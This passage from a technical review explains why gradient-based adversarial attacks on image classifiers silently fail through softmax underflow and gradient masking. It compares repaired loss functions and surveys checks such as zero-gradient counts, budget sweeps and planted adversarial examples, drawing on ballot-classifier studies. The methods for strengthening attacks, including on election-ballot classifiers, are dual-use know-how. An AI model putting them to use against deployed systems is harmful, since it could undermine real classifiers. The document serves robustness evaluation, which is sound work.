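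Croce and Hein later tried the output-layer repair on neural level sets, a 2019 defence that trains a network by controlling where its decision boundaries lie. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was useless. Dividing the logits, which does not change any predictions, was enough to make the estimate of robustness much more accurate.

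The divisor is hard to choose. Dividing the logits by 1,000 works when the gap between them is 5,000, but it shrinks a gap of 5 to 0.005, which makes the softmax output nearly uniform.

### Four replacement losses

The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) loss, from 2017, drops the softmax and uses the difference between two logits. The DLR loss, used in AutoAttack, divides that difference by another logit difference. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) introduced MIFPE ("minimising the impact of floating-point errors"), which keeps cross-entropy but divides each image's logits by that image's own logit gap, with the scaled gap, T, set to about 1. T-MIFPE, the 2025 version by Yu and colleagues, replaces this constant with a value, t\*, recomputed at every step.

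$$\begin{aligned}
\text{C\&W} &= \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y \\
\text{DLR} &= \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} \\
\text{MIFPE} &= \text{CE}\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y\right) \\
\text{T-MIFPE} &= \text{CE}\left(\frac{t^{*} z}{\Delta},\, y\right)
\end{aligned}$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits.

The table compares the losses on the cat image from the introduction, which has logits of 5.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and 1.0 for fox. It gives the weight each loss puts on raising (+) or lowering (−) each logit, rescaled so that the positive weights add up to 1.

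| Loss | Cat (true) | Dog | Fox | Gradient in 32 bits if all logits are 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1 | +0.73 | +0.27 | Zero |
| C&W | −1 | +1 | 0 | Same direction |
| DLR | −0.25 | +1 | −0.75 | Same direction |
| MIFPE | −1 | +0.58 | +0.42 | Same direction |
| T-MIFPE | −1 | +0.61 | +0.39 | Same direction |

All four replacements prevent underflow in the softmax, but they push the image in different directions. The fox class contributes nothing to the C&W gradient. MIFPE gives that class more weight than ordinary cross-entropy does, because dividing the logits by 3 brings those of the two rival classes closer together.

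DLR's gradient lowers the fox logit more strongly than the cat logit, because a larger denominator also raises the loss. This effect fades as the image approaches the decision boundary, where DLR's gradient points in the same direction as C&W's. The stronger push on the fox may help explain why untargeted DLR left a higher robust accuracy than C&W on all 30 networks in Yu and colleagues' tests. DLR did better in Croce and Hein's tests, where average robust accuracy under APGD across 43 ℓ∞ models was 0.9 percentage points lower with DLR than with C&W. C&W was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models, and at most 5 points better.

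New implementations of MIFPE can easily get the gradient wrong by differentiating Δ, which the program must treat as a constant. In PyTorch, this means detaching Δ. With two classes, the scaled gap is always exactly 1, so the loss is 0.313 for every correctly classified image. If the program also differentiated Δ, the gradient there would be zero.

With MIFPE, the divisor changes from step to step, so the value of the loss is a poor guide to progress. This affects APGD, which decides when to halve its step size by checking whether the loss has risen. A program should instead measure progress by the difference between the unscaled logits, and it should guard against dividing by zero when the two largest logits are equal.

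T-MIFPE chooses t\* to make one part of the gradient as large as possible. With two classes, t\* is 1.28 whatever the gap. It is 1.29 for the cat image and 2.10 for a ten-class network whose other nine classes are tied. These values are close enough to 1 that T-MIFPE and MIFPE should perform similarly.

Once the model misclassifies an image, T-MIFPE uses a different rule that can raise the scaled gap to the underflow threshold. This rule cannot affect robust accuracy if the program saves each adversarial example as soon as it finds it.

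### What T-MIFPE achieves

Yu and colleagues tested these losses in the same basic attack, which ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. They took AutoAttack's results from RobustBench for comparison. The table shows the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | C&W | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
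|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

On neural level sets, where the gaps run into the thousands, changing the loss lowers measured robust accuracy by 39 percentage points. Any of the four replacements reveals most of the problem, and plain C&W does marginally better than T-MIFPE. Yu and Xu give a striking comparison in a separate table. One step of FGSM with MIFPE left 49.76% accuracy, while 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy left 79.79%. (The caption names TRADES as the network, but the figures match those for neural level sets.)

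T-MIFPE gains about two points over cross-entropy on TRADES, and from 0.6 to 3.2 points on the other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested under ℓ∞, excluding neural level sets. Computing the scale takes very little time compared with a pass through the network. A single 100-step attack comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on four of the five networks in the table.

The evidence that T-MIFPE improves on MIFPE is weak. On the 29 networks that appear in both papers, T-MIFPE's figures are lower than the 2023 figures for MIFPE on 12, higher on 11 and equal on 6. The step-size schedules differ slightly, but a real advantage should still be visible. The cross-entropy, C&W and DLR figures in the 2025 paper match the 2023 ones to the last digit on every shared network, even though the stated schedule changed from linear to cosine, so Yu and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier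 paper. The copying is unlikely to matter much, because adding a step-size schedule changed the TRADES results by less than 0.1 points in the 2023 tests.

MMA, which trains a network to keep images far from its decision boundaries, is the clear exception in the table. The network's accuracy is 47.24% under MIFPE and 47.05% under T-MIFPE, more than seven points higher than under AutoAttack. More accurate softmax arithmetic evidently does not overcome whatever makes this network hard to attack.

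On another MMA network, Croce and Hein found that untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left 50.26% accuracy, even with five random starts. The targeted version, which aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, left 41.74%. Neither version uses exponentials, which suggests that the improvement came from the choice of target. Yu and colleagues derived a targeted form of T-MIFPE but tested only the untargeted one.

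Gradient-based attacks can also miss adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to the loss. An MNIST network with fast adversarial training kept 86.59% accuracy under T-MIFPE, but only 83.07% in Croce and Hein's tests with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An evaluator who adopts MIFPE or T-MIFPE should therefore still run a targeted attack and a gradient-free one.

### Whether rounding explains the smaller gains

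Underflow explains the result on neural level sets, but it cannot explain the two points on TRADES. Yu and Xu found no gap above 10 on that network. At a gap of 10, the rival's weight is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which 32 bits can store with a relative error of less than one part in ten million. Even if the program computes the true class's entry by subtracting 1 from a rounded probability, the error is less than 0.1%.

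Yu and Xu still attribute the smaller gains to rounding error. Their main evidence comes from an attack that rescales the logits at every step to keep the scaled gap at a chosen value, T. On TRADES, the attack works best when T is about 1. In a separate half-precision calculation for a two-class problem, the relative error in the gradient is also smallest near 1. They conclude that rounding error drives the attack's performance.

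They also repeated the attack on TRADES in 16, 32 and 64 bits to test whether more precision would help, and the results count against their explanation. Ordinary PGD gave almost the same robust accuracy in all three formats, and the results varied similarly with T, apart from the different underflow thresholds. Going from 16 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about four trillion times smaller, so if these errors had caused a two-point overestimate, it should have disappeared.

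Yu and Xu take this result to show that extra precision is not a practical remedy. A simpler reading is that rounding did not cause the overestimate.

A more likely cause is that rescaling changes how much each rival class contributes. For example, an image close to the decision boundary of a ten-class network might have a logit of 0.50 for the true class, 0.45 for the nearest rival and 0.10 for each of the other eight.

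| Loss | Weight on nearest rival | Weight on the other eight together |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15% | 85% |
| MIFPE | 99% | 1% |

With cross-entropy, the attack puts most of the weight on eight classes that are far from overtaking the true one. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 20, which concentrates almost all the weight on the one class that is about to overtake it. Further from the boundary, where the gap is larger than 1, MIFPE instead spreads the weight more evenly. The attack therefore targets several classes early on and mainly one near the end. These effects would occur even in exact arithmetic.

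This offers another explanation for a pattern that Yu and Xu observed on TRADES, in images on which cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the true class's lead fell quickly to nearly zero and then stayed just above it, whereas under MIFPE it kept falling and became negative. They suggest that rounding error grows as the lead shrinks, but an attack that keeps pushing towards eight distant classes could stall at the same place.

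Another of their experiments does not clearly support the weighting explanation, because it changed both the scale of the logits and the number of rivals. They used underflow deliberately to remove the lowest-ranked logits from the gradient, which required rescaling the logits by a different amount each time. The attack grew stronger as more logits were included, but at such large scales most of the remaining rivals would have had negligible weights anyway.

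The results for C&W provide cleaner evidence that the rival classes matter. C&W has no exponentials, so it avoids the softmax's rounding errors, but it uses only one of the nine rivals. It was still the weaker attack on YOPO, a faster form of adversarial training, leaving 47.02% accuracy compared with 46.05% for cross-entropy.

Unusually small logits can also weaken an attack. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) studied 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks. In one, by Jin and Rinard, the logits were close to zero and no prediction had a probability above 0.51. Underflow was impossible in this network, but rescaling the logits before the softmax still reduced robust accuracy under APGD from 52.34% to 18.29%.

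Schwinn and colleagues think the attack failed because the loss barely changed from one step to the next. The weights on the wrong classes may also have contributed, since a nearly flat softmax gives them almost equal weight. But focusing on the nearest wrong class is not enough by itself, because C&W does that and still left accuracy at 47.78%. Adding random noise to the rescaled outputs, so that the attack tried a wider range of wrong classes, helped reduce accuracy to 7.54%.

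### A two-class test

A network with only two classes would separate the two explanations. It has a single rival, so the gradient after multiplying the logits by a positive number c is

$$\nabla L = c\, p_{\text{rival}} \, \nabla (z_{\text{rival}} - z_y)$$

Changing c changes the length of this gradient but not its direction. PGD discards the length under an ℓ∞ budget and normally rescales the gradient to a fixed length under an ℓ2 budget. In exact arithmetic, PGD would therefore take identical steps from the same starting point with cross-entropy, MIFPE or C&W.

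A tester could train a robust network on two CIFAR-10 classes, confirm that its gaps stay below about 10, and attack it with each loss. If MIFPE keeps its two-point advantage, rounding is the likely cause. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from the weights on the rivals. Plain PGD with a fixed step-size schedule would suit this test better than APGD, which adjusts its step size according to the loss value, because the MIFPE loss has a constant value. Repeating the test in 16 bits would make any rounding effect easier to see.

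Results on the two-class ballot classifiers are inconclusive. Mahmood and colleagues found that cross-entropy and a logit difference agreed within 0.2 points on one transformer but differed by 23 points on another, where large gaps between logits may have caused underflow.

### The error bound behind T-MIFPE

T-MIFPE's claim to an optimal scale depends on the assumption that the rounding error is fixed. Yu and colleagues look at the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the two largest logits. Its size is proportional to c(1 − p₁), where c is the scale and p₁ is the largest probability after scaling. They define the relative error as a rounding error ε divided by this size. For the worst case, they give ε a fixed value in each format: 2⁻¹⁰ in 16 bits, 2⁻²³ in 32 bits and 2⁻⁵² in 64 bits. With ε fixed, the relative error is smallest when this part of the gradient is largest, and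 t\* is the scaled gap at which that happens.

Those values are the distance from 1 to the next number in each format, so they are reasonable error bounds for numbers near 1. Floating-point numbers are closer together near zero, so the rounding error shrinks with the number. At a gap of 20, for example, the rival's weight is 2.06 × 10⁻⁹. The fixed 32-bit bound allows an error 58 times as large as this weight, but the actual error from storing it is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. Making a gradient larger therefore improves its accuracy only if it was small enough to be subnormal or to underflow.

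The assumption is most accurate when a program computes 1 − p₁ by subtraction, because p₁ is close to 1 and its rounding error is then nearly constant. But the program multiplies the result by c, which scales the error by the same factor as the gradient. The relative error from this step keeps falling as the scaled gap shrinks, so it has no minimum at t\*. In Yu and Xu's half-precision plot, the error does rise again below a scaled gap of 1, but the plot covers only one step on one example and does not establish a general rule.

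The choice of t\* affects the attack by changing the weights on the rivals, but the theory was not designed to choose those weights well. The formula for t\* also has t\* on both sides, so a program has to solve it numerically at each step. MIFPE with a constant of 1 gives similar results, is the simpler choice for a new benchmark, and leaves one less calculation to reproduce.

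## Detecting an attack that has failed without an error message

When every gradient is zero, an attack still runs to the end and yields a high robust accuracy. Testers can catch this by looking for results that a working attack could not produce, such as a classifier that stays accurate even when the attack can change the input without limit.

Most of the checks below come from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. They think some useless defences would pass every check, and some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one. Other researchers have since automated several of the checks and devised a test that plants an adversarial example for the attack to find.

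### The ballot classifiers

The study of ballot classifiers by Mahmood and colleagues is a good example because some of its attacks fail several checks, and changing the loss then reveals the right answers. The classifiers label the bubble in a 40 × 50 pixel greyscale image as marked or unmarked by a voter. One training set, Gray-B, has 42,679 images of blank or filled bubbles. The other, Gray-C, adds 423,703 "swatches", artificial patches of random noise that stand in for faint or stray marks.

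Mahmood and colleagues trained six undefended classifiers on each set: a linear support vector machine (SVM), three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two transformers (CaiT and Twins). All but one of the twelve trained models were more than 99.9% accurate on plain bubbles. A network trained on such an easy task can make extremely confident predictions, with very large logit gaps.

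The hypothetical attacker is a ballot printer who adds faint noise to blank bubbles. In one example, if 12% of voters leave a race blank and the margin is two percentage points, noise that works on only 10% of ballots reverses the result, under the study's assumptions about how voters react to rejected ballots.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to see gradient masking in networks without a defence. Defended networks can also develop it by accident. According to *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), TRADES training can lead to masking and overestimated robustness, so a tester should check each trained network separately.

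### Counting zero gradients

The check that needs the least compute takes one forward and one backward pass per image. The tester computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and records its largest absolute value. If that value is exactly zero, a PGD step leaves the image unchanged.

Mahmood and colleagues ran this check on three of the classifiers, using 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that each had classified correctly. The table gives the number of zero gradients on the first step of PGD, and its last column gives the robust accuracy measured with APGD with cross-entropy at a budget of 255/255.

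| Classifier | Training set | Zero gradients, marked (of 500) | Zero gradients, blank (of 500) | Robust accuracy at 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Gray-B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-B | 500 | 0 | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-B | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| SVM | Gray-C | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-C | 498 | 0 | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-C | 23 | 156 | 64.4% |

At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so the last column should contain only zeros. In the first five rows, the share of images that survived matches the share with zero gradients almost exactly. For ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, however, 17.9% of images had zero gradients but 64.4% survived. An image can start with a usable gradient and lose it later, so testers should count zero gradients at every step.

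A non-zero gradient may still be wrong. One way to test it is to choose a direction v and compare the slope that the gradient predicts with the slope measured over a short distance η:

$$v \cdot \nabla L(x) \;\approx\; \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

*DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence of that name, compares the two slopes along ten random directions per ImageNet image. They typically differed by between 0.001 and 0.01, and the median length of the gradient was 1.67. *DRIFT* presents this as evidence that the gradients were informative. But if these are absolute differences, many could be as large as the predicted slope itself. A standard input for the tested network has about 150,000 values, so for a gradient of length 1.67 the predicted slope in a random direction is only about 0.004. Dividing the difference by the predicted slope, or testing along the gradient itself, would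 give a clearer answer.

The slope comparison can also miss the failure on the ballots. When the stored probability of the true class is exactly 1, the loss is 0 and stays 0 for small changes to the image. The measured slope and the gradient are then both 0, so they agree.

### Larger and unlimited budgets

Any adversarial example within a small budget is also within a larger one, so robust accuracy can never rise with ε. A rise means that the attack failed at the larger budget, as in DEEPSEC's results on MNIST. Under cross-entropy, SimpleCNN trained on Gray-C rises very slightly, from 49.8% at 64/255 to 50.0% at 255/255. Two other ballot networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, fail this check by a wide margin:

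| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Gray-C, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, Gray-C, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
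| ResNet-20, Gray-B, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

On VGG-16, APGD fooled the network on every image at 64/255 but missed 45.3% of them at 255/255.

On ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, robust accuracy under ordinary PGD was 16.6% at every budget, while under APGD it rose to nearly 65% as the budget grew. This may be because APGD begins with steps of 2ε. With a large budget, the first step may move an image into a region where the gradient is zero.

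Testers can unknowingly disable the check that loss rises with the attack budget if they report only the best result found at each budget or any smaller one. This is a valid way to report robustness, but the reported loss can never fall as the budget grows, so the curve's shape cannot show whether the attack failed. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, reports robustness this way and, for this reason, also keeps the separate runs. In 5 of 40 distinct cases, the loss in those runs did not rise steadily with the budget.

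With an unlimited budget, the attack should succeed on 100% of images. For pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 is unlimited. ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B passes the previous check because its accuracy under cross-entropy never rises, but it fails this one because that accuracy stays at 100%.

SimpleCNN's 50% accuracy could mislead a tester who expects accuracy to fall to that of random guessing, which is also 50% on two equally common classes. But the attack almost certainly fooled the network on all the blank bubbles and none of the marked ones. Results for each class would show the problem.

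An attack can pass both budget checks and still be too weak at the budget of interest. On Twins trained on Gray-C, an attack using the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 24.3% at 4/255 and 0% at every larger budget tested. With the logit-difference loss, robust accuracy at 4/255 was only 1.1%.

### Comparing different attacks

An iterative attack should do better than a single-step attack. If it does worse, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for one image, and trying a smaller step size if the loss keeps moving in the wrong direction.

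ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B appears to fail this comparison. At 255/255, Mahmood and colleagues report 0% robust accuracy under FGSM and 100% under PGD, APGD and PGD with momentum. But the FGSM figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that the gradient was zero on the first step for all 1,000 images. FGSM has only one step, so it should have left every image unchanged.

The FGSM results are labelled as cross-entropy, but at every budget they are within 0.3 percentage points of APGD's results with the logit difference. The FGSM run may have used the logit difference by mistake. If it did use cross-entropy, something else about the run must have avoided the zero gradients. If FGSM had met the same zero gradients as the iterative attack, the two would probably have agreed.

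White-box attacks should also do better than black-box attacks, since they can use everything a black-box attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image. Even a few images on which only the black-box attack succeeds are worth investigating, although they may barely change the average. Testers can run a simple gradient-free attack by trying 10,000 or more random perturbations per image. If this finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD could do better.

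Some black-box attacks would also have had difficulty with the ballot networks. An attack that uses only the output probabilities gets no information from them while they remain exactly 1 and 0. The attacker then needs either the logits or an attack that uses only the predicted label, which usually takes many more queries.

The comparison is less informative for random defences. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a randomised CIFAR-10 network kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for random defences. The researchers say this order is expected when gradients are informative. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, randomness also defeats many gradient-free attacks, so Square Attack may instead have done worse because the outputs were noisy.

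### More steps, more starts and a different loss

A tester can check whether an attack has converged by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it succeeds on more images. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite cases that needed a million. They also advise trying at least ten random starting points.

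A stuck attack passes the doubling test because, with a zero gradient, 200 steps achieve no more than 100. Random starts can help an image escape the zero gradient, but Mahmood and colleagues do not consider them a dependable solution for the ballot images. Zero gradients are so common for these images that an attack can reach another after its first step.

Changing the loss is the most informative check in this study. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, which is the logit difference used in the C&W loss and cannot underflow in the softmax. With this loss, robust accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 255/255 on all twelve models and never rose as the budget increased. On the SVM and CaiT, robust accuracy under this loss and under cross-entropy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points at every budget, which suggests that cross-entropy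 worked properly on those two models.

The correction also matters at small budgets. Mahmood and colleagues judge changes of up to 8/255 to be imperceptible on screen. At that budget, ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C has a measured robust accuracy of 30.4% under the cross-entropy attack. Its true robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is zero, because the logit-difference attack succeeded on every one.

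An attack that gives the same result with two different losses may still have failed, so agreement between losses is weaker evidence than disagreement. Saturated units inside a network can make the gradient zero whatever loss the attack uses, as in the sigmoid networks that Brendel and Bethge trained to test a defence proposed by Nayebi and Ganguli.

### Why image A had a zero gradient

Mahmood and colleagues attribute the zero gradients to underflow in 32-bit arithmetic, made worse by TF32. They illustrate this with two similar swatches, A and B, both labelled as marks. ResNet-20 has a zero gradient on A but not on B.

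| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "mark" | 49.218 | 18.516 |
| Logit for "blank" | −48.582 | −18.059 |
| Logit gap | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| Probability of "blank", recomputed | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Probability of "blank", as reported | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For image A, the paper calculates the probability by dividing e^(−48.582), about 8.0 × 10⁻²², by about 2.4 × 10²¹, and says that the result underflows to zero. But the result is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, a subnormal number about 240 times the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can store it to within about 0.2%, so the probability becomes zero only if the software or hardware sets subnormals to zero.

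They say they confirmed the calculation in Octave, a program for numerical computing. Octave uses 64-bit numbers by default, and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ is far above the smallest positive number that 64-bit format can represent. Octave would not have reproduced the zero unless they switched to 32 bits and also set subnormals to zero.

The general explanation is still plausible, because many of the other ballot images may have gaps above 104, where the probability becomes zero even with subnormals. For image A, the GPU code probably set subnormals to zero, although averaging the loss over a batch of about 500 images or more would also round the gradient to zero. A tester could distinguish these causes by running image A alone and printing its smaller probability before the backward pass. A value of zero would suggest that the softmax caused the failure, and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ would mean that the gradient vanished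 later.

TF32 is unlikely to have caused a zero in the softmax, since it covers the same range of normal numbers as ordinary 32-bit precision. Its shorter mantissa can alter the logits slightly, but that could narrow the gap between them as easily as widen it. By default, PyTorch also uses TF32 for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications, so it would not apply to the last layer or the softmax.

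TF32 could, however, reduce the gradient to zero later in the backward pass. It has only 10 mantissa bits, so the smallest positive number it can represent is 2⁻¹³⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴¹. A gradient near 10⁻⁴³ would become zero when it entered a convolution. This would explain a zero gradient at the pixels, but Mahmood and colleagues report seeing the zero at the softmax, which the backward pass reaches before any convolution.

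In image B, where the gap is 36.6, rounding may remove the term that lowers the "mark" logit and leave only the one that raises the "blank" logit. B still passes the zero-gradient check. The damage may be small here, because each logit is almost the negative of the other and the two terms probably push the pixels in similar directions.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Several of these checks are easy to automate. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six warning signs for gradient-based attacks and suggest a repair for each:

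| Indicator | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Substitute a smooth function for the faulty part (BPDA), or bypass the softmax |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance of the image | Average the loss over random draws |
| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the network | Return the best image found |
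| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving noticeably at the end | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the real target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The tester checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, and fixes any problem they reveal. The next three indicators require the attack's results. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators has revealed a problem, the tester runs it on a few images with an unlimited budget.

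The fourth indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. Suppose an attack minimises a loss whose best value falls from 2.0 at the start to 0.5 at step 90 and 0.4 at step 100. The last ten steps account for 0.1 of the total drop of 1.6, or about 6%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack needs more steps.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. They also found that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. This is harmless in an ordinary test, but a transfer test would then run the target model on an unaltered image.

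They repeated flawed evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then made the repairs:

| Defence | Main problems flagged | Original robust accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, silent successes, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss, silent successes, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
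| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failed | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | No usable gradient, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failed | 75% | 3% |

The indicators gave no warnings on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained one. For k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, some warnings remained after the repair, so even 9% may be too high.

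The results are good evidence that the indicators can recognise these failures, but weaker evidence that a tester could repair the evaluation of an unfamiliar defence. Pintor and colleagues chose most of these cases because earlier work had already shown the evaluations to be wrong, and for some they could follow a published repair. They acknowledge that adapting the loss to a defence is hard to automate. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues say in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that it cannot be automated. They broke 13 defences, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

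The appendix to *Indicators of Attack Failure* explains that the thresholds come from the models in the study. This matters little for the instability indicator, because the two unstable defences averaged 41% and 100%, while the others stayed at about 3% or below. A tester needs more than one indicator, because an attack that cannot move looks stable and fully converged. In the appendix, defensive distillation scored exactly zero for both instability and late improvement for this reason.

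Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD with two losses, cross-entropy and DLR, and neither was reliable alone. The attack on defensive distillation left 99% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. The attack on Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a defence that detects adversarial inputs, left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

They then ran APGD on six defences with no known evaluation errors, five of them from RobustBench. With an unlimited budget, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every defence, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because an attack with an unlimited budget can get stuck in a flat region that it would never reach with a budget of 8/255. One of the six was an MMA network, a type on which untargeted attacks can overestimate robustness by several points, yet it had the fewest failures.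 Such failures are a good reason to try another attack, but their number is a poor guide to the size of the error.

Attacks in the ballot study also failed to transfer when Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned their adversarial images. They computed the attacks on the classifier alone, although the scanned images also passed through a network that removes noise. At 16/255, VGG-16 misclassified every altered blank bubble on screen but none after printing. ResNet-20's accuracy after printing rose from 96.2% at 16/255 to 99.6% at 32/255, so these attacks fail the budget check even with the repaired loss. An attack computed on both networks might do better.

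The choice of norm also affects how well an attack works after printing. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) replaced the swatches with synthetic ticks, crosses and scribbles, and printed 144,000 adversarial images. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks worked best on screen, while ℓ1 or ℓ2 worked best on paper, depending on the model.

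### Planting an adversarial example

All the checks so far look for signs of failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem that they know has a solution. For each test image, the tester takes these steps:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Generate some random images well inside the perturbation budget and at least one on its boundary.
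3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner images in one class and the boundary images in another. Skip the test image if this layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new network. Each boundary image is an adversarial example within the budget, so the attack should find one.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the test images. The tester also tries a similar number of random perturbations, because the test is too easy if these often succeed.

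Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to flawed evaluations of 13 published defences, and it caught 11. In one case, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because the code had left a normalisation layer in training mode, which changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After the researchers froze the layer and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted examples every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

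The two misses had different causes. For one defence, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time, so even a weak attack could pass the test. For the other, the attack code was sound, but the evaluators had given it the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so on images the network already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test cannot catch this error because the new network always classifies the original image correctly.

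A new last layer could also hide the failure seen on the ballots. If its logits were much smaller than the original network's, cross-entropy would no longer underflow and the attack would pass the test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original's.

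## Checking that rounding has not changed the verdict

Even when an attack works, numerical errors can make a benchmark count an image wrongly. The tester must check whether the altered image is within the perturbation budget and whether the network misclassifies it, and rounding can change either answer. Rounding can also invalidate a robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

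### A budget of eight grey levels

As a decimal, 8/255 is about 0.03137. A tester who types 0.031 sets the budget to 7.905 grey levels (steps on the 256-step scale) instead of 8. On the leading CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench, an attack at 8/255 lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, an average of 2.5 per grey level. At that rate, the missing 0.095 of a level raises the measured accuracy by about 0.24 points, more than a third of the gap between the first and second models. If the attack can use only whole grey levels, the largest permitted change drops from 8 to 7.

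A correct budget can also cause trouble if the check is too strict. Suppose an attack raises a pixel from grey level 120 to 128, exactly the permitted amount. In 32-bit arithmetic, the change appears to be too large:

| Quantity | Value in 32 bits |
|---|---|
| 128/255 | 0.501960814 |
| 120/255 | 0.470588237 |
| Difference | 0.031372577 |
| Budget, 8/255 | 0.031372551 |

Rounding errors in the stored pixels put the difference 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ over the limit, so the check needs a small tolerance. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ comfortably covers this error and is only about 1/4,000 of a grey level, whereas a tolerance of 10⁻³ would let the difference exceed the limit by a quarter of a level. If both images contain only whole grey levels, the tester can compare integers and needs no tolerance.

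Attack code should not treat the tolerance as extra budget. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to stay strictly inside the limit. Its program computes the lowest and highest permitted values of each pixel. If either bound is too far from the original value, the program moves it one floating-point number closer at a time until the difference passes the check in both 32 and 64 bits.

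### Saving an image in 8 bits

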